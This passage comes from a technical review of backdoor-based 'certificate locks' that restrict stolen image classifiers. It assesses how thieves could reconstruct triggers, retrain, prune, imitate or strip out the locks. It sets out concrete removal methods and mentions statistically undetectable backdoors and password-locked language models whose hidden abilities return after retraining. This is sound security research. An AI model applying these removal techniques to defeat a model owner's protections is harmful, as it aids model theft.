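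Smoothing is also a poor fit for this opponent. Cohen and colleagues designed it against changes too small for a person to notice, but a thief running a stolen classifier can paste on a pattern of any size because nobody else checks the pictures. More fundamentally, the guarantee applies to g, the whole procedure of adding noise and taking a vote, and the thief, who has the weights of f, can skip both steps. Training with noise may still make f harder to attack, but the proof doesn't cover f on its own.

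A proof that covers opponents who have the weights would need a different basis. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a backdoor that nobody can exploit without its key, even with all the weights, provided that a standard cryptographic problem is hard. Their backdoor produces misleading inputs and doesn't lock the model, so it is a theoretical precedent rather than a replacement for the certificate.

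### An old pattern against a new lock

Without a guarantee for large patterns, the case for smoothing depends on the experiment in which the reconstructed pattern stopped working. Yang and colleagues write that "the same adaptive trigger" that had restored over 90% accuracy failed on the smoothed networks, which suggests that they reused the pattern they had found for the unsmoothed network. If so, they didn't test what a real thief would do. The smoothed network is different because it was trained on a noisy version of the certificate, and a thief would search it for a new pattern. Other passages refer to what the attack "achieves" on the smoothed model, which could mean a new search, but the paper doesn't describe one.

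Their explanation for the failure also suggests that the attacker reused an old pattern instead of searching again on the smoothed network. They argue that the smoothed network responds to a noisy certificate, whereas the attacker's pattern is clean. But a new search could add noise at every step, so it would find a pattern that works with noise. And if the owner's program adds noise to every picture before the vote, the attacker's pattern becomes noisy too.

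The Tiny ImageNet results are especially hard to interpret. For ResNet-18, the pattern gave only 14.1% before smoothing, so the drop to 12.9% afterwards doesn't show that smoothing helped. For ResNet-50, the pattern still gave 10.8% after smoothing, more than two thirds of the 15.6% that customers get.

The figures also vary within the paper. For the smoothed ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the introduction gives 9.25% with the reconstructed pattern and 9.47% without it, while the table gives 14.18% and 14.34%. The authorised accuracy at the same noise level is 73.9% in one passage and 78.48% in the table. The reconstructed pattern gives no advantage in either version, so these discrepancies matter less than the missing search.

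That search would be easy to run because the code is public. The experimenter would start from several random patterns, add fresh noise at each step, drop the penalty on large masks, and measure accuracy on pictures not used in the search. The smoothed ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 accepts at least one pattern that gives 78.5% accuracy, the one customers use. If accuracy stayed near 14% over repeated searches, that would be the first good evidence that noise hides the certificate. If it came close to 78.5%, customers would have given up 16 points of accuracy for noise that doesn't hide the certificate.

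## Whether the lock survives retraining, pruning and imitation

A thief who can't find the certificate may try to make it unnecessary. If the thief has a copy of the network, they can retrain it until it classifies pictures correctly without the certificate, or delete weights in the hope of removing the lock. A thief who can only send queries can train a substitute on the network's answers.

### What removal should cost

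A thief can always ignore the stolen weights and train a new network. A lock is therefore worth having if removing it takes about as much data and computing as starting again. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) set this standard for a related purpose, stopping people from retraining public models for harmful tasks. They count an attacker as partly successful if retraining the protected model works better than training from scratch but worse than retraining an unprotected one.

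Let A_locked(n) be the accuracy on ordinary pictures that a thief reaches with n correctly labelled pictures, starting from the locked weights. Let A_free(n) be the accuracy with the same pictures and computing from the best starting point that costs nothing. The lock holds if

A_locked(n) ≤ A_free(n)

for every n that a thief could plausibly collect. Small values of n matter most, because training from scratch on a few hundred pictures works badly and the stolen weights could save the most work. The free starting point may be random weights or a public pretrained network. Gao and colleagues build ModelLock on public networks, so their thief can download the same one and retrain that instead.

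The experiment should also let the thief try several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, because a poor choice can make any lock look strong. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a better test, in which the attacker tries four learning rates on a model that works normally but resists retraining. The locked model needs 4.8 times as many training tokens to reach its best result as the unlocked model needs to match it. It also needs 8 operations per weight and token instead of 6, so retraining it takes about 6.4 times as much compute. This ratio is a useful way to report resistance, but 6.4 times the compute for retraining an unlocked model may still be far less than training from scratch requires.

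### Retraining for a different task

In the ActiveDaemon paper, Ren and colleagues retrained their locked networks for 50 passes on image sets other than the original. The table gives the percentage accuracy after retraining, first with the certificate and then without it.

| Locked on | Retrained on CIFAR-10 | Retrained on CIFAR-100 | Retrained on traffic signs | Retrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
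| CIFAR-10 | | 34.2 / 26.4 | 22.4 / 16.2 | 12.9 / 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.8 / 13.3 | | 25.4 / 27.9 | 16.3 / 23.6 |
| ImageNet, 400 classes | 44.2 / 39.2 | 27.4 / 29.3 | 29.3 / 28.9 | |

Retraining damaged the lock, since in most cases the certificate stopped making much difference, but the networks classified poorly with or without the certificate. Ren and colleagues conclude that an attacker would do better to train a new model from scratch, which they call "safer and more efficient". Their normally trained ResNet-18 baseline, which scores 93.4% on CIFAR-10, supports this.

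However, the paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are for the new image set or the original one. If they are for the new set, 50 passes of ordinary training should have produced much better classifiers. Deng and colleagues took a normal network that had learned a different set of ten classes, retrained it on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes, and reached about 85%. If the figures are for the original set, they mostly measure how much the network forgot while learning the new one. Ren and colleagues also didn't retrain an unlocked network in the same way, so the lock may not be the reason for the low accuracy.

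The more obvious threat is retraining on the model's original task. Someone who steals a classifier of dog breeds wants to classify dog breeds, and probably has some labelled photographs of dogs. Gao and colleagues also assume that the thief wants the model for its original task. Retraining on dogs uses the knowledge that made the model worth stealing and has to change only what the network does with it when the certificate is missing, whereas retraining on traffic signs replaces that knowledge. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) treats these as two separate attacks, one with a small part of the original data and one with a new data set.

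### Retraining for the same task

Yang and colleagues tested this threat on Authority Backdoor by retraining a locked network for 10 passes on 100 ordinary pictures with true labels. They report that unauthorised accuracy "increased by a negligible 0.4%", from 0.55% to 0.15%. That is a decrease, so they may have swapped the two numbers. Authorised accuracy fell from 89.33% to 89.31%.

The retraining test used only 1,000 pictures, counting repeats, while 200 passes through CIFAR-10 come to ten million. The 0.02-point change in authorised accuracy may only mean that retraining barely changed the weights, though Yang and colleagues take it as a sign of resistance. They don't give the learning rate, the image set or the result of training a new network on the same 100 pictures. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020) tested a different lock with more retraining, using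 a forged key for 30 passes on 100 pictures, as many as Yang and colleagues used, and on 500 and 1,000. Accuracy rose with the number of pictures but stayed far below that of the correct key.

By far the best test of certificate locks comes from Pei and colleagues, who built two of them for comparison with LymphNode. One used a visible 3×3 patch as the certificate, and the other used a faint fixed noise pattern. They assumed a thief who had 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 correctly labelled pictures, and retrained the locked network on them for 50 passes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures recovered to about 53% for both certificate locks, compared with about 95% for the original network. It recovered to 52.5% for LymphNode and 54.9% for a lock that adds special layers to the network.

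Four locks with such different designs all ended within three points of one another, which is suspicious. LymphNode leaves the normal network's weights in place and only adds noise to its signals, so it should recover much faster than a network trained on false labels. Pei and colleagues used a single learning rate, so the retraining method may have limited all four.

HPNN, a lock that ties the network's calculations to a key stored in hardware, was much less resistant to retraining with the same share of the data. *Deep-Lock* cites a result in which retraining with 10% of the training data brought HPNN to 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.4% on Fashion-MNIST.

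The 53% and 78.5% figures are hard to interpret without A_free, which neither source reports. Pei and colleagues' imitation experiment gives a rough estimate. A substitute trained on an unlocked ResNet-18's predictions for 5,000 queries reached 56.3% on CIFAR-10. By that measure, the locked weights in their test gave the thief no advantage, and HPNN's gave about 22 points. However, a new network trained on 5,000 true labels would probably do better than 56.3%, because the unlocked model's predictions were sometimes wrong and the query images may not have come from CIFAR-10. The certificate locks may therefore have met the cost standard, but only against a single, limited attack.

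SecureNet, a lock published in *Neural Networks* in 2024, also uses backdoor training. There is almost no evidence on whether it survives retraining, pruning or imitation. Yang and colleagues write that retraining can remove it, but they give no figures.

### Evidence from non-transferable models

More tests come from research on non-transferable learning, which aims to train a network that works on one kind of picture (the source) and fails on another (the target). Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) point out in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* that a certificate lock is a special case, with certified pictures as the source and ordinary ones as the target.

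They attacked five such methods on two photograph collections, CIFAR and STL, using 10% of the training set and up to 50 passes. For each kind of attack, the table shows the best result among the variants they tried, as percentage accuracy on the blocked pictures.

| Method | Before the attack | Labelled pictures, last layer retrained | Labelled pictures, whole network retrained | Unlabelled pictures |
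|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 24.5 | 72.9 | 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 12.1 | 58.4 | 43.6 |

A normal network trained only on the source pictures scored 65.7% on the target pictures, so retraining more than undid SOPHON's protection. Against CUTI-domain, an attack with labelled pictures reached only 15.9%, while one with unlabelled pictures, which trains the network on its own guesses, reached 63.8%. A thief who has labels can ignore them, so the lower score was due to a weak attack and isn't evidence of a strong lock. The 53% in Pei and colleagues' test, or Yang and colleagues' 0.15%, could also be due to weak attacks.

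Hong and colleagues also tried attacks that used only source pictures, the situation of a thief who has some certified pictures but no labelled ordinary ones. Plain retraining on them had little effect on four of the five methods. An attack called TransNTL raised accuracy on the blocked pictures to between 44% and 64%. It distorts the source pictures slightly and trains the network to give the same answers as it did before the distortion. This exploits a side effect of the protection: even small changes to source pictures make these networks perform badly. If TransNTL were used on a certificate lock, some distortions would damage the certificate while the network was still trained to give the correct answer, so it might learn to classify pictures without the certificate. No one seems to have tried this.

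These networks separate two collections of photographs, whereas a certificate lock separates two versions of the same photograph. Because the versions are so similar, what the network learned from one might carry over to the other even more easily. But Hong and colleagues didn't train a new network on the same 10% of the data either, so their results show that retraining works, not how much effort it saves.

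### Training the lock to resist

Yang and colleagues added a penalty to help the lock withstand retraining. After the usual lock training, they trained the network further on ordinary pictures with true labels, but reversed the sign of the cross-entropy so that training increased the error. They argue that anyone who tries to restore the right answers then faces a steep "uphill" slope.

The slope seems to run the other way. Let p be the probability that the network gives the true class. The formulas in Deng and colleagues' paper show how cross-entropy changes with that class's score s:

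d(−ln p) / ds = p − 1

Retraining therefore pushes the score up with a force of 1 − p. If the penalty has lowered p to 0.001, the force is 0.999, almost the largest possible. The penalty makes the thief start further from the right answer, but the changes that would raise the owner's training loss lower the thief's. The layers beneath the scores could still make the thief's loss hard to reduce, so only a proper retraining test can settle whether the lock survives.

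The penalty also has drawbacks. If Yang and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, the authorised accuracy of 89.3% was almost five points below their main result. An unauthorised accuracy below 1% would also be far enough below chance to reveal the true class. Without any training, a thief could try reversing the signs of the last layer's weights so that the class with the lowest score gets the highest.

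SOPHON's penalty is based on how the network performs during simulated retraining. At each round, the owner's program copies the network and retrains the copy for 50 steps as an attacker would, with varying learning rates. It measures the copy's error along the way, then changes the original weights so that future copies do worse. Between these updates, it trains the network normally on its proper task. Deng and colleagues also replace the reversed cross-entropy with −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the true class. The slope of this loss with respect to the true class's score is p, so it shrinks as p approaches zero, which keeps the owner's training stable.

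The test used a network trained to recognise ten ImageNet classes, which the attacker retrained for CIFAR-10. The results after 20 passes easily met the cost standard.

| Starting point | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.7% |
| Normal pretrained network | up to 85.1% |
| Ordinary non-transferable network | up to 86.7% |
| SOPHON | up to 15.2% |

Compared with training from scratch, an attacker would gain 24 points by starting from the ordinary non-transferable network and lose 47 by starting from SOPHON. The protection lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. But Hong and colleagues later retrained their own SOPHON networks to 72.9% accuracy on blocked pictures, and they warn that such defences may fail against kinds of retraining the owner did not simulate. Nobody appears to have combined SOPHON's penalty with a certificate lock.

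### What stays inside a locked network

Gao and colleagues argue that a thief can't easily retrain a model locked with ModelLock for ordinary pictures, because it learned from "a completely different distribution". That seems inconsistent with their method, which uses few editing steps to keep the photograph intact, so that a dog in oil-pastel style still has a dog's ears and muzzle.

Every certificate lock has to leave useful filters in the network. To classify a certified cat, the network needs filters that respond to fur, ears and eyes, and the same filters process the uncertified picture, which differs only by a few pixels or some faint noise. The owner can't remove them without making the network useless to customers. The lock can only change how later layers combine the filters' signals when the certificate is absent, and faint traces of the classes remain even just before the scores.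 The network therefore has much less to learn when a thief retrains it than it would if training started from random weights.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, retraining only the last layer left accuracy on the blocked pictures almost unchanged, while retraining every layer raised it by more than 40 points for three of the five methods. The earlier layers had apparently been passing too little usable information about the class to the last layer, but could soon supply it again once they were retrained. A small amount of retraining has also often restored the hidden abilities of language models locked with a password.

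Some certificate locks may take less retraining than that to remove. If a lock with a fixed false class amounts to an offset, a thief has to adjust only one constant per class, which is ten numbers for CIFAR-10. A few dozen labelled pictures could be enough, but no published work has tested this.

However, useful filters don't guarantee that retraining will be easy. SOPHON's network was excellent on its original task but a worse starting point than random weights under the retraining that Deng and colleagues tried. An owner can make at least some kinds of retraining difficult, but among the recipes for certificate locks, only Yang and colleagues' includes a penalty meant to do this.

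### Pruning

Pruning removes the weights closest to zero, usually to make a network smaller. Large networks have many weights that contribute little, so a program can set many of them to zero before accuracy falls. Pruning needs no labelled pictures and hardly any computing, so a lock that it removed would be worthless by the cost standard.

Ren and colleagues pruned ActiveDaemon networks by increasing amounts and measured authorised and unauthorised accuracy. Pruning never produced a network that worked without the certificate. With less than 60% of the weights removed, authorised accuracy stayed above 82.2% on CIFAR-10 and 70.3% on the ImageNet selection, down from 92.4% and 75.4%. Beyond 60%, unauthorised accuracy fluctuated slightly, then fell back as the network stopped working. On ImageNet, it was still near 1% with 71% of the weights removed. M-LOCK and ADIP lost authorised accuracy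 with fewer weights removed than ActiveDaemon did.

This is good evidence that pruning alone doesn't remove the lock, but the result is unsurprising because a network that can't detect the certificate stays locked. A serious thief would prune the network and then retrain it, and Ren and colleagues didn't test that combination.

Pei and colleagues offer only an argument that LymphNode would survive pruning. Its noise is in the channels that matter most for classification, so normal pruning would spare them, and removing them would ruin the classifier. But a thief who can edit the model can delete the noise and keep the channels, and Pei and colleagues concede that such a person could find and bypass the protection.

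### Imitation through queries

An outsider who can only query the model has no weights to retrain or prune. In Ren and colleagues' imitation test, the attacker had the training pictures but not their labels, sent the pictures to the model, and trained a substitute on the answers and scores it returned. The table gives the substitute's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| Model that supplied the answers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 400 classes |
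|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | 89.2% | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| M-LOCK | 10.1% | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| ActiveDaemon | 9.7% | 1.3% | 4.2% |

Ren and colleagues mention only 2,500 queries, which seems too few to reach 89.2%. Pei and colleagues' attacker needed 50,000 queries to reach 85.2% with an unlocked ResNet-18, so each of the 2,500 queries may be a batch of pictures.

The CIFAR results follow from the false answers, which the substitute learns to repeat. When Pei and colleagues increased the number of queries from 1,000 to 50,000, a substitute for LymphNode only improved from 13.7% to 15.3% accuracy, while the substitute for the unlocked model improved from 42.9% to 85.2%.

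This protection depends on the label rule, since a thief can decode a substitute's next-class answers as easily as the original's. The ImageNet results suggest a leak under other rules too. M-LOCK's substitute was right 7.9% of the time, but the paper reports only 1.2% for the locked model itself on ordinary pictures. ActiveDaemon's substitute was right 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% for its locked model. A substitute can't learn to name 400 classes from answers that contain no information about them, so the locked models' output scores probably carried some information about the true class. Ren and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

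Gao and colleagues claim that attackers can't extract ModelLock either, because it performs badly on ordinary pictures. All these results assume that the imitator has no certificate. Someone who has one can stamp a copy of each picture, send it to the model, and attach the answer to the unstamped original. A new network trained on these pairs learns from almost entirely correct labels and doesn't need a certificate. Any paying customer can do this. In Pei and colleagues' test on the unlocked model, which should be roughly comparable, 50,000 queries produced a copy that scored 85.2%, compared with 92.5% for the original.

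A thief with a copy of the model and a reconstructed certificate can do the same on their own computer, with no limit on queries. The thief then needs the labelled pictures only to find the certificate. After that, the locked network can label as many more pictures as the thief wants for retraining.

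## Managing users and hardware, compared with other kinds of lock

A company that sells access to a classifier has to identify each customer, add new ones, and cut off those who stop paying. M-LOCK's certificate does none of this, because all customers stamp their pictures with the same few pixels, like a shared password. If one customer publishes the stamp, the owner has to train a new classifier, replace the old file wherever it runs, and give every paying customer a new stamp. Stolen copies of the old file will still work with the old stamp. The owner could train a separate classifier for each customer, but a thousand customers would require a thousand training runs.

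### A name in every certificate

ActiveDaemon's encoder embeds the customer's name in the noise, so two customers have different certificates for the same photograph. The name has 64 bits, enough for eight characters. Using only 26 letters and ten digits, that allows 36⁸ names, or about 2.8 trillion. Ren and colleagues compare this with a capacity of 1 for M-LOCK and 252 for ADIP.

All eighteen random strings that Ren and colleagues tried unlocked the ImageNet classifier, and the decoder read 98.5% to 99.9% of the bits back correctly. They mention experiments "for thousands of users" but report results only for these eighteen.

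They also don't report how often the decoder got a whole name right. If 1.5% of the transmitted bits are wrong, each picture has on average about two wrong bits out of 127, and the error-correcting code can repair up to ten. But if the errors are concentrated in a few pictures, or if the 98.5% already includes the repairs, the service would misidentify some customers.

The classifier seems to accept all of the trillions of names, which makes them less useful than they sound. Ren and colleagues trained it on certificates with many random strings, always with true labels, so nothing in the training taught it to distinguish one string from another. The owner can therefore add a customer without retraining, but a name that the owner has cancelled or never issued should work as well as any other.

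Customers receive the encoder and enter the name string themselves, so they can invent a name or use someone else's. Random names make this harder on an online service. With a million customers and 2.8 trillion possible names, an impostor would need about 2.8 million guesses to find a valid one. Each name then has to stay secret. If names are easy to guess, the name in a leaked picture is poor evidence of who leaked it.

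For customers with weak devices, Ren and colleagues suggest sending the encoder's weights to the server with the pictures and adding the noise there. The weights then serve as the customer's password, which is about 8 MB (2 million weights at four bytes each).

### Shutting a customer out

Ren and colleagues handle revocation with a database. The customer uploads a certified picture, the server decodes the name and looks it up, and the customer gets a correct answer only if the account is still valid. They suggest that the string could hold an Amazon access key, but such keys normally have at least 20 characters and the string holds eight, so in practice it would have to be a customer number.

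This is ordinary account management, which an online service can provide without locking the classifier. Ren and colleagues also recommend ActiveDaemon for devices with no internet connection. The lock works there, but the device can't check the database, so a former customer can keep using the classifier indefinitely.

The owner could ship the decoder and a list of cancelled names with the classifier, but the list would be a check separate from the classifier, so anyone with the files could delete it. The owner could instead train the next version to give false answers for cancelled names. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it may be difficult because the names differ only in faint noise. A former customer could also refuse the update. Ren and colleagues write that they are still working on a defence against former staff and legitimate users who expose the scheme.

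### Tying the certificate to a device

If a device adds the certificate, customers don't have to handle the secret. M-LOCK's scratched camera lens would do this, but a scratch on a lens is far out of focus. It would probably appear as haze or glare that changes with the light rather than as a few bright pixels, so the owner would have to train the classifier on pictures taken through such a lens. If every car had the same scratch, it would again be a shared password, and if every car had its own, each would need its own classifier.

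Authority Backdoor uses a chip's fingerprint. Chips of the same design differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, and a circuit can turn these differences into bits that another chip is very unlikely to reproduce. The chip is hard to copy, but once the device has turned the fingerprint into a fixed patch, anyone who can read a picture on its way to the classifier can cut out the patch and paste it onto other pictures. Yang and colleagues' own search found working patterns without intercepting any pictures, using only the weights and some labelled pictures.

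Their accuracy figures measure only the classifier, which gives the same answer whether the patch came from a real chip, a simulated one or a few lines of code. To judge the device, a buyer would need to know how reliably a chip reproduces its fingerprint as it warms up and ages, and how often two chips produce similar fingerprints. As with unique scratches, a classifier trained on one chip's patch works only with that chip, unless every chip uses its fingerprint to unlock the same stored patch.

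The binding is secure only if nobody can read the picture between the device and the classifier. Both would have to run in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory other programs can't read. The owner could then do without a certificate by keeping the whole classifier there, but space is limited. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives about 10 MB as the typical size of secure memory, while the ResNet-18 that Pei and colleagues used has 11.2 million weights, which take up about 45 MB.

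A digital signature would prevent the copying in another way. The device signs each picture with a private key that never leaves it, and the network checks the signature with a matching public key. A signature for one picture isn't valid for any other. The weights contain only the public key, so if the signature scheme is sound, someone with a copy of the weights can't use them to compute a valid certificate. A network can check the signature in its own layers, because neurons with suitable weights act as logic gates. But every bit of the signature has to arrive intact. A common type has 512 bits, and if the device hid them in the least significant bits of the pixel values, JPEG compression would destroy them.

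The signed message could include a customer number and an expiry date. That would allow revocation without an internet connection, if the customer can't set back the device's clock. But the check produces a single yes or no, and someone with the weights can set that value to "yes" and skip the signature.

### Editing a finished network

Owners can also lock a network without poisoning any data. Sutton and colleagues do this by editing a finished network, which requires no training data or further training. They give the filter that detects the patch random weights. Ordinary pictures rarely match these weights, so the filter's output can be set to zero for those pictures. A program then searches for the patch that activates the filter most strongly.

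Let b be the constants that the last layer originally adds to the class scores, and r the random ones that replace them. Sutton and colleagues connect the filter to the class scores with weights (b − r)/γ, where γ is the signal that the patch produces. When a picture carries the patch, the constants add up to

r + γ · (b − r)/γ = b

Without the patch the signal is zero, and only r remains.

Sutton and colleagues prove two bounds on how often an ordinary picture activates the filter by accident. One covers the random choice of the filter. For a filter with many weights, it is approximately

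P ≤ V / (d · (Δ − m)²)

where V is the total variance of the signals that the filter receives, d is the number of its weights, m is the size of the average input signal and Δ is the threshold for detection. A larger d makes accidents rarer, which is why a filter in a very early layer is less reliable.

The other bound uses observations from test pictures. It is 4.3% after 2,000 independent observations without an accidental detection, and 1.0% after 50,000. When Sutton and colleagues tested the filter alone, no ordinary picture activated it as strongly as the optimised input did. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than the observed performance, but it requires no assumptions about what the pictures look like.

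Neither bound covers a thief who searches for a patch. The filter's weights are in the file, so a thief who finds the filter can repeat the owner's search. Recovering the constants may be even easier. The file also contains r and the connecting weights. Sutton and colleagues argue that nobody can restore b without knowing γ, but γ is a single number, so a thief could try a range of values on a few labelled pictures and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. In this simple form, the lock adds the same amounts to the class scores of every ordinary picture, and such an offset is easy to undo.

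Sutton and colleagues present this as the simplest case. For practical use, they recommend several filters and several sets of spoiled constants, and they agree that the lock has to be disguised. No one has tested how well a disguised version would withstand a thief who knows the method.

This lock has a clear advantage over poisoning for managing customers. The owner can give each customer the same network with a different filter and patch, and can replace a leaked patch without retraining. For random filters with d weights, the chance that two overlap by more than θ is less than e^(−dθ²/2), where 1 means identical. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, so the chance of an overlap above 0.5 is less than 10⁻³¹. One customer's patch is therefore very unlikely to open another's copy. But two customers could find the locks by comparing their files, because only a few weights differ.

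### A check on exact digits

Before it switches off the noise, a network locked with LymphNode checks 32 chosen values in the output of its first layer. It takes the sixth binary digit after the point from each:

bit = ⌊|y| · 2⁶⌋ mod 2

Here y is one of the values, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The noise stops only if all 32 bits match the key. If the digits of ordinary pictures behave like coin tosses, about one such picture in 4.3 billion (2³²) passes by accident.

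Pei and colleagues needed only 50 to 100 pictures to tune the noise, and the pictures don't have to come from the owner's data. Noise tuned on CIFAR-10 created a gap of 71 points between authorised and unauthorised accuracy on a CIFAR-100 classifier, and up to 51 points on STL-10. On a laptop graphics card, the lock added about one millisecond to each classification.

In a forgery test, a network trained on 500 intercepted pairs of ordinary and certified pictures forged a fixed 3×3 patch every time and a faint fixed noise pattern 23.8% of the time. It never forged LymphNode's credential. This is strong evidence against using a fixed patch when pictures may leak, but the attack was badly suited to LymphNode, because such a network produces approximations and the credential depends on exact digits.

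Someone with the first layer's weights could look for the digits directly. Each of the 32 chosen values has the same digit in every certified picture, while the other values' digits vary. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the first layer outputs about 65,000 values. If the other digits vary like coin tosses, 30 certified pictures should be enough to single out the 32.

Pei and colleagues exclude this opponent by assuming that the device hides the network's weights and signals. LymphNode therefore protects a network only while it is inside a sealed device. If the file leaks, a thief can delete the noise from it.

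### Leaving part of the network out

AdaLoc, the lock by Wang and colleagues, sets about 5% of the network to zero and keeps the original values as the key. It picks the filters or neurons with the largest weights in each layer, and authorised users unlock the network by writing the original values back. The owner needs no training data to lock the network. Without the key, a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.4% to 1.2%.

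The accompanying proof is less convincing than the experiment. It shows that removing 5% of each layer's weights lowers an upper limit on the variance of the scores by at least 5% per layer. With 18 layers, up to 40% of the original limit remains. Even a large reduction wouldn't guarantee wrong answers, because the classifier picks the class with the highest score, and that class stays the same if all the scores shrink equally.

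In a retraining test of AdaLoc, a thief with up to 20% of the training data recovered at most 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues don't report what a new network would achieve with the same data. In Pei and colleagues' imitation experiment, 10,000 pictures, the equivalent of 20% of CIFAR-10, were enough to train a substitute to 66.2% accuracy. So either AdaLoc gives the thief an unusually bad starting point or the attack was weak.

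AdaLoc's main purpose is to keep the lock intact when the owner updates the model. The owner retrains only the withheld weights and sends authorised users a new key. When Wang and colleagues adapted networks with three earlier locks to CIFAR-100, those networks reached 76% to 87% accuracy without a key, compared with 1.0% for AdaLoc. None of the three was a certificate lock, but the owner of a poisoned classifier would probably have to include poisoned data in every update to keep the lock intact.

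The design that makes AdaLoc convenient also keeps old keys working. Because the rest of the network never changes, an old key fits every later copy of the file and restores the version that key came from. Changing the key protects new abilities but doesn't take the old ones away from people who hold an old key. Wang and colleagues leave revocation to future work.

Deep-Lock withholds more, because it makes every weight unreadable without the key. It also needs no training data. But according to Pei and colleagues, the device has to decrypt the weights for every query, which makes the method too slow for real-time use on small devices.

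Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, also withhold numbers that the network needs, and they give each customer a different version. Many networks contain layers that multiply their signals by a scale factor and add a constant. A passport layer calculates both numbers from a secret set of signals, called the passport, and the network works properly only with the correct passport. Each customer receives a network, a matching passport and a licence certificate.

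CHIP links these with a chameleon hash. A cryptographic hash turns data into a short code, and finding two inputs with the same code is normally practically impossible. A chameleon hash makes it easy for anyone who holds a secret key. The owner can therefore create many passports that lead to the same signature, without extensive retraining for each new customer. Xu and colleagues intend this to work both on a server and in files that customers run themselves, and to let the owner trace a resold copy.

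A paying customer may still be able to remove a passport layer. In the basic design, the scale factor and the constant depend on the weights and the passport but not on the picture, so the customer could calculate them once, store them in an ordinary layer, and pass on a network that needs no passport.

Deep-Lock and AdaLoc both keep the real weights in an authorised computer's memory while it runs the model, so the customer can save them unless a protected area prevents it. M-LOCK's customers never receive an unlocked network, although they can use certified queries to train one.

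### When a thief can cut out the gate

Ren and colleagues originally argued that the lock should be trained into the weights because a thief could remove a separate detector. This argument works well against LymphNode and signature checks, because both leave a complete, normal network behind the gate. It applies only partly to Sutton and colleagues' lock. A thief who deletes that lock's filter still has the random constants in place and must find the original ones, but this takes far less work than retraining the network.

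The argument doesn't apply to Deep-Lock or AdaLoc, whose locked files lack information the network needs and so have no gate to remove. A poisoned classifier's file contains everything needed for correct answers, and a search can find a pattern that triggers them. Training the lock into the weights makes it harder to remove than a separate gate, but it hides less than encryption does.

The locks also differ in what the owner needs to build them, what their designers can prove, and how many customers they can distinguish.

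| Lock | Data needed | What the theory covers | Secrets for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-LOCK | full training set | nothing | one for everybody |
| ActiveDaemon | full training set | nothing about forged certificates | a name each, but any name works |
| Sutton and colleagues | none | accidental unlocking | a patch and a copy each |
| LymphNode | 50 to 100 pictures, possibly public | accidental unlocking | one per model |
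| AdaLoc | none, except for updates | size of the scores without the key | one per version |
| CHIP | training set for the master network | forged passports | a passport and a copy each |
| Deep-Lock | none | depends on the encryption | one per encrypted copy |
| Signature check | none for the check itself | forged signatures | practically unlimited |

### When to choose poisoning

Poisoning makes the most sense for an owner who has all the labelled data and is about to train a classifier anyway, because the lock then adds little work. The result is an ordinary network file, which matters if the classifier has to run on someone else's device, where the owner can't install a decryption program or rely on protected memory. The device only needs to receive stamped pictures.

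The lock is also more practical when there are few users and they rarely change. A factory that runs one classifier on its own cameras can use a shared secret, and retraining after a leak would be inconvenient but manageable. The lock would stop an employee who copied the file and tried it on ordinary pictures, as long as they had no certified pictures and didn't know how to search for a certificate.

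For a network that is already trained, editing the weights is quicker, and it works even if the training data are gone. If the device has a small protected memory, the owner can keep AdaLoc's key there. For a ResNet-18, the key would take up at most about 4.5 MB, even including the next layer's connections to the removed filters. On an online service, ordinary accounts can manage customers and revoke their access, so a poisoned lock is useful mainly as a second barrier in case the model file leaks. The server can then stamp each picture after the customer logs in, so customers never need the certificate.
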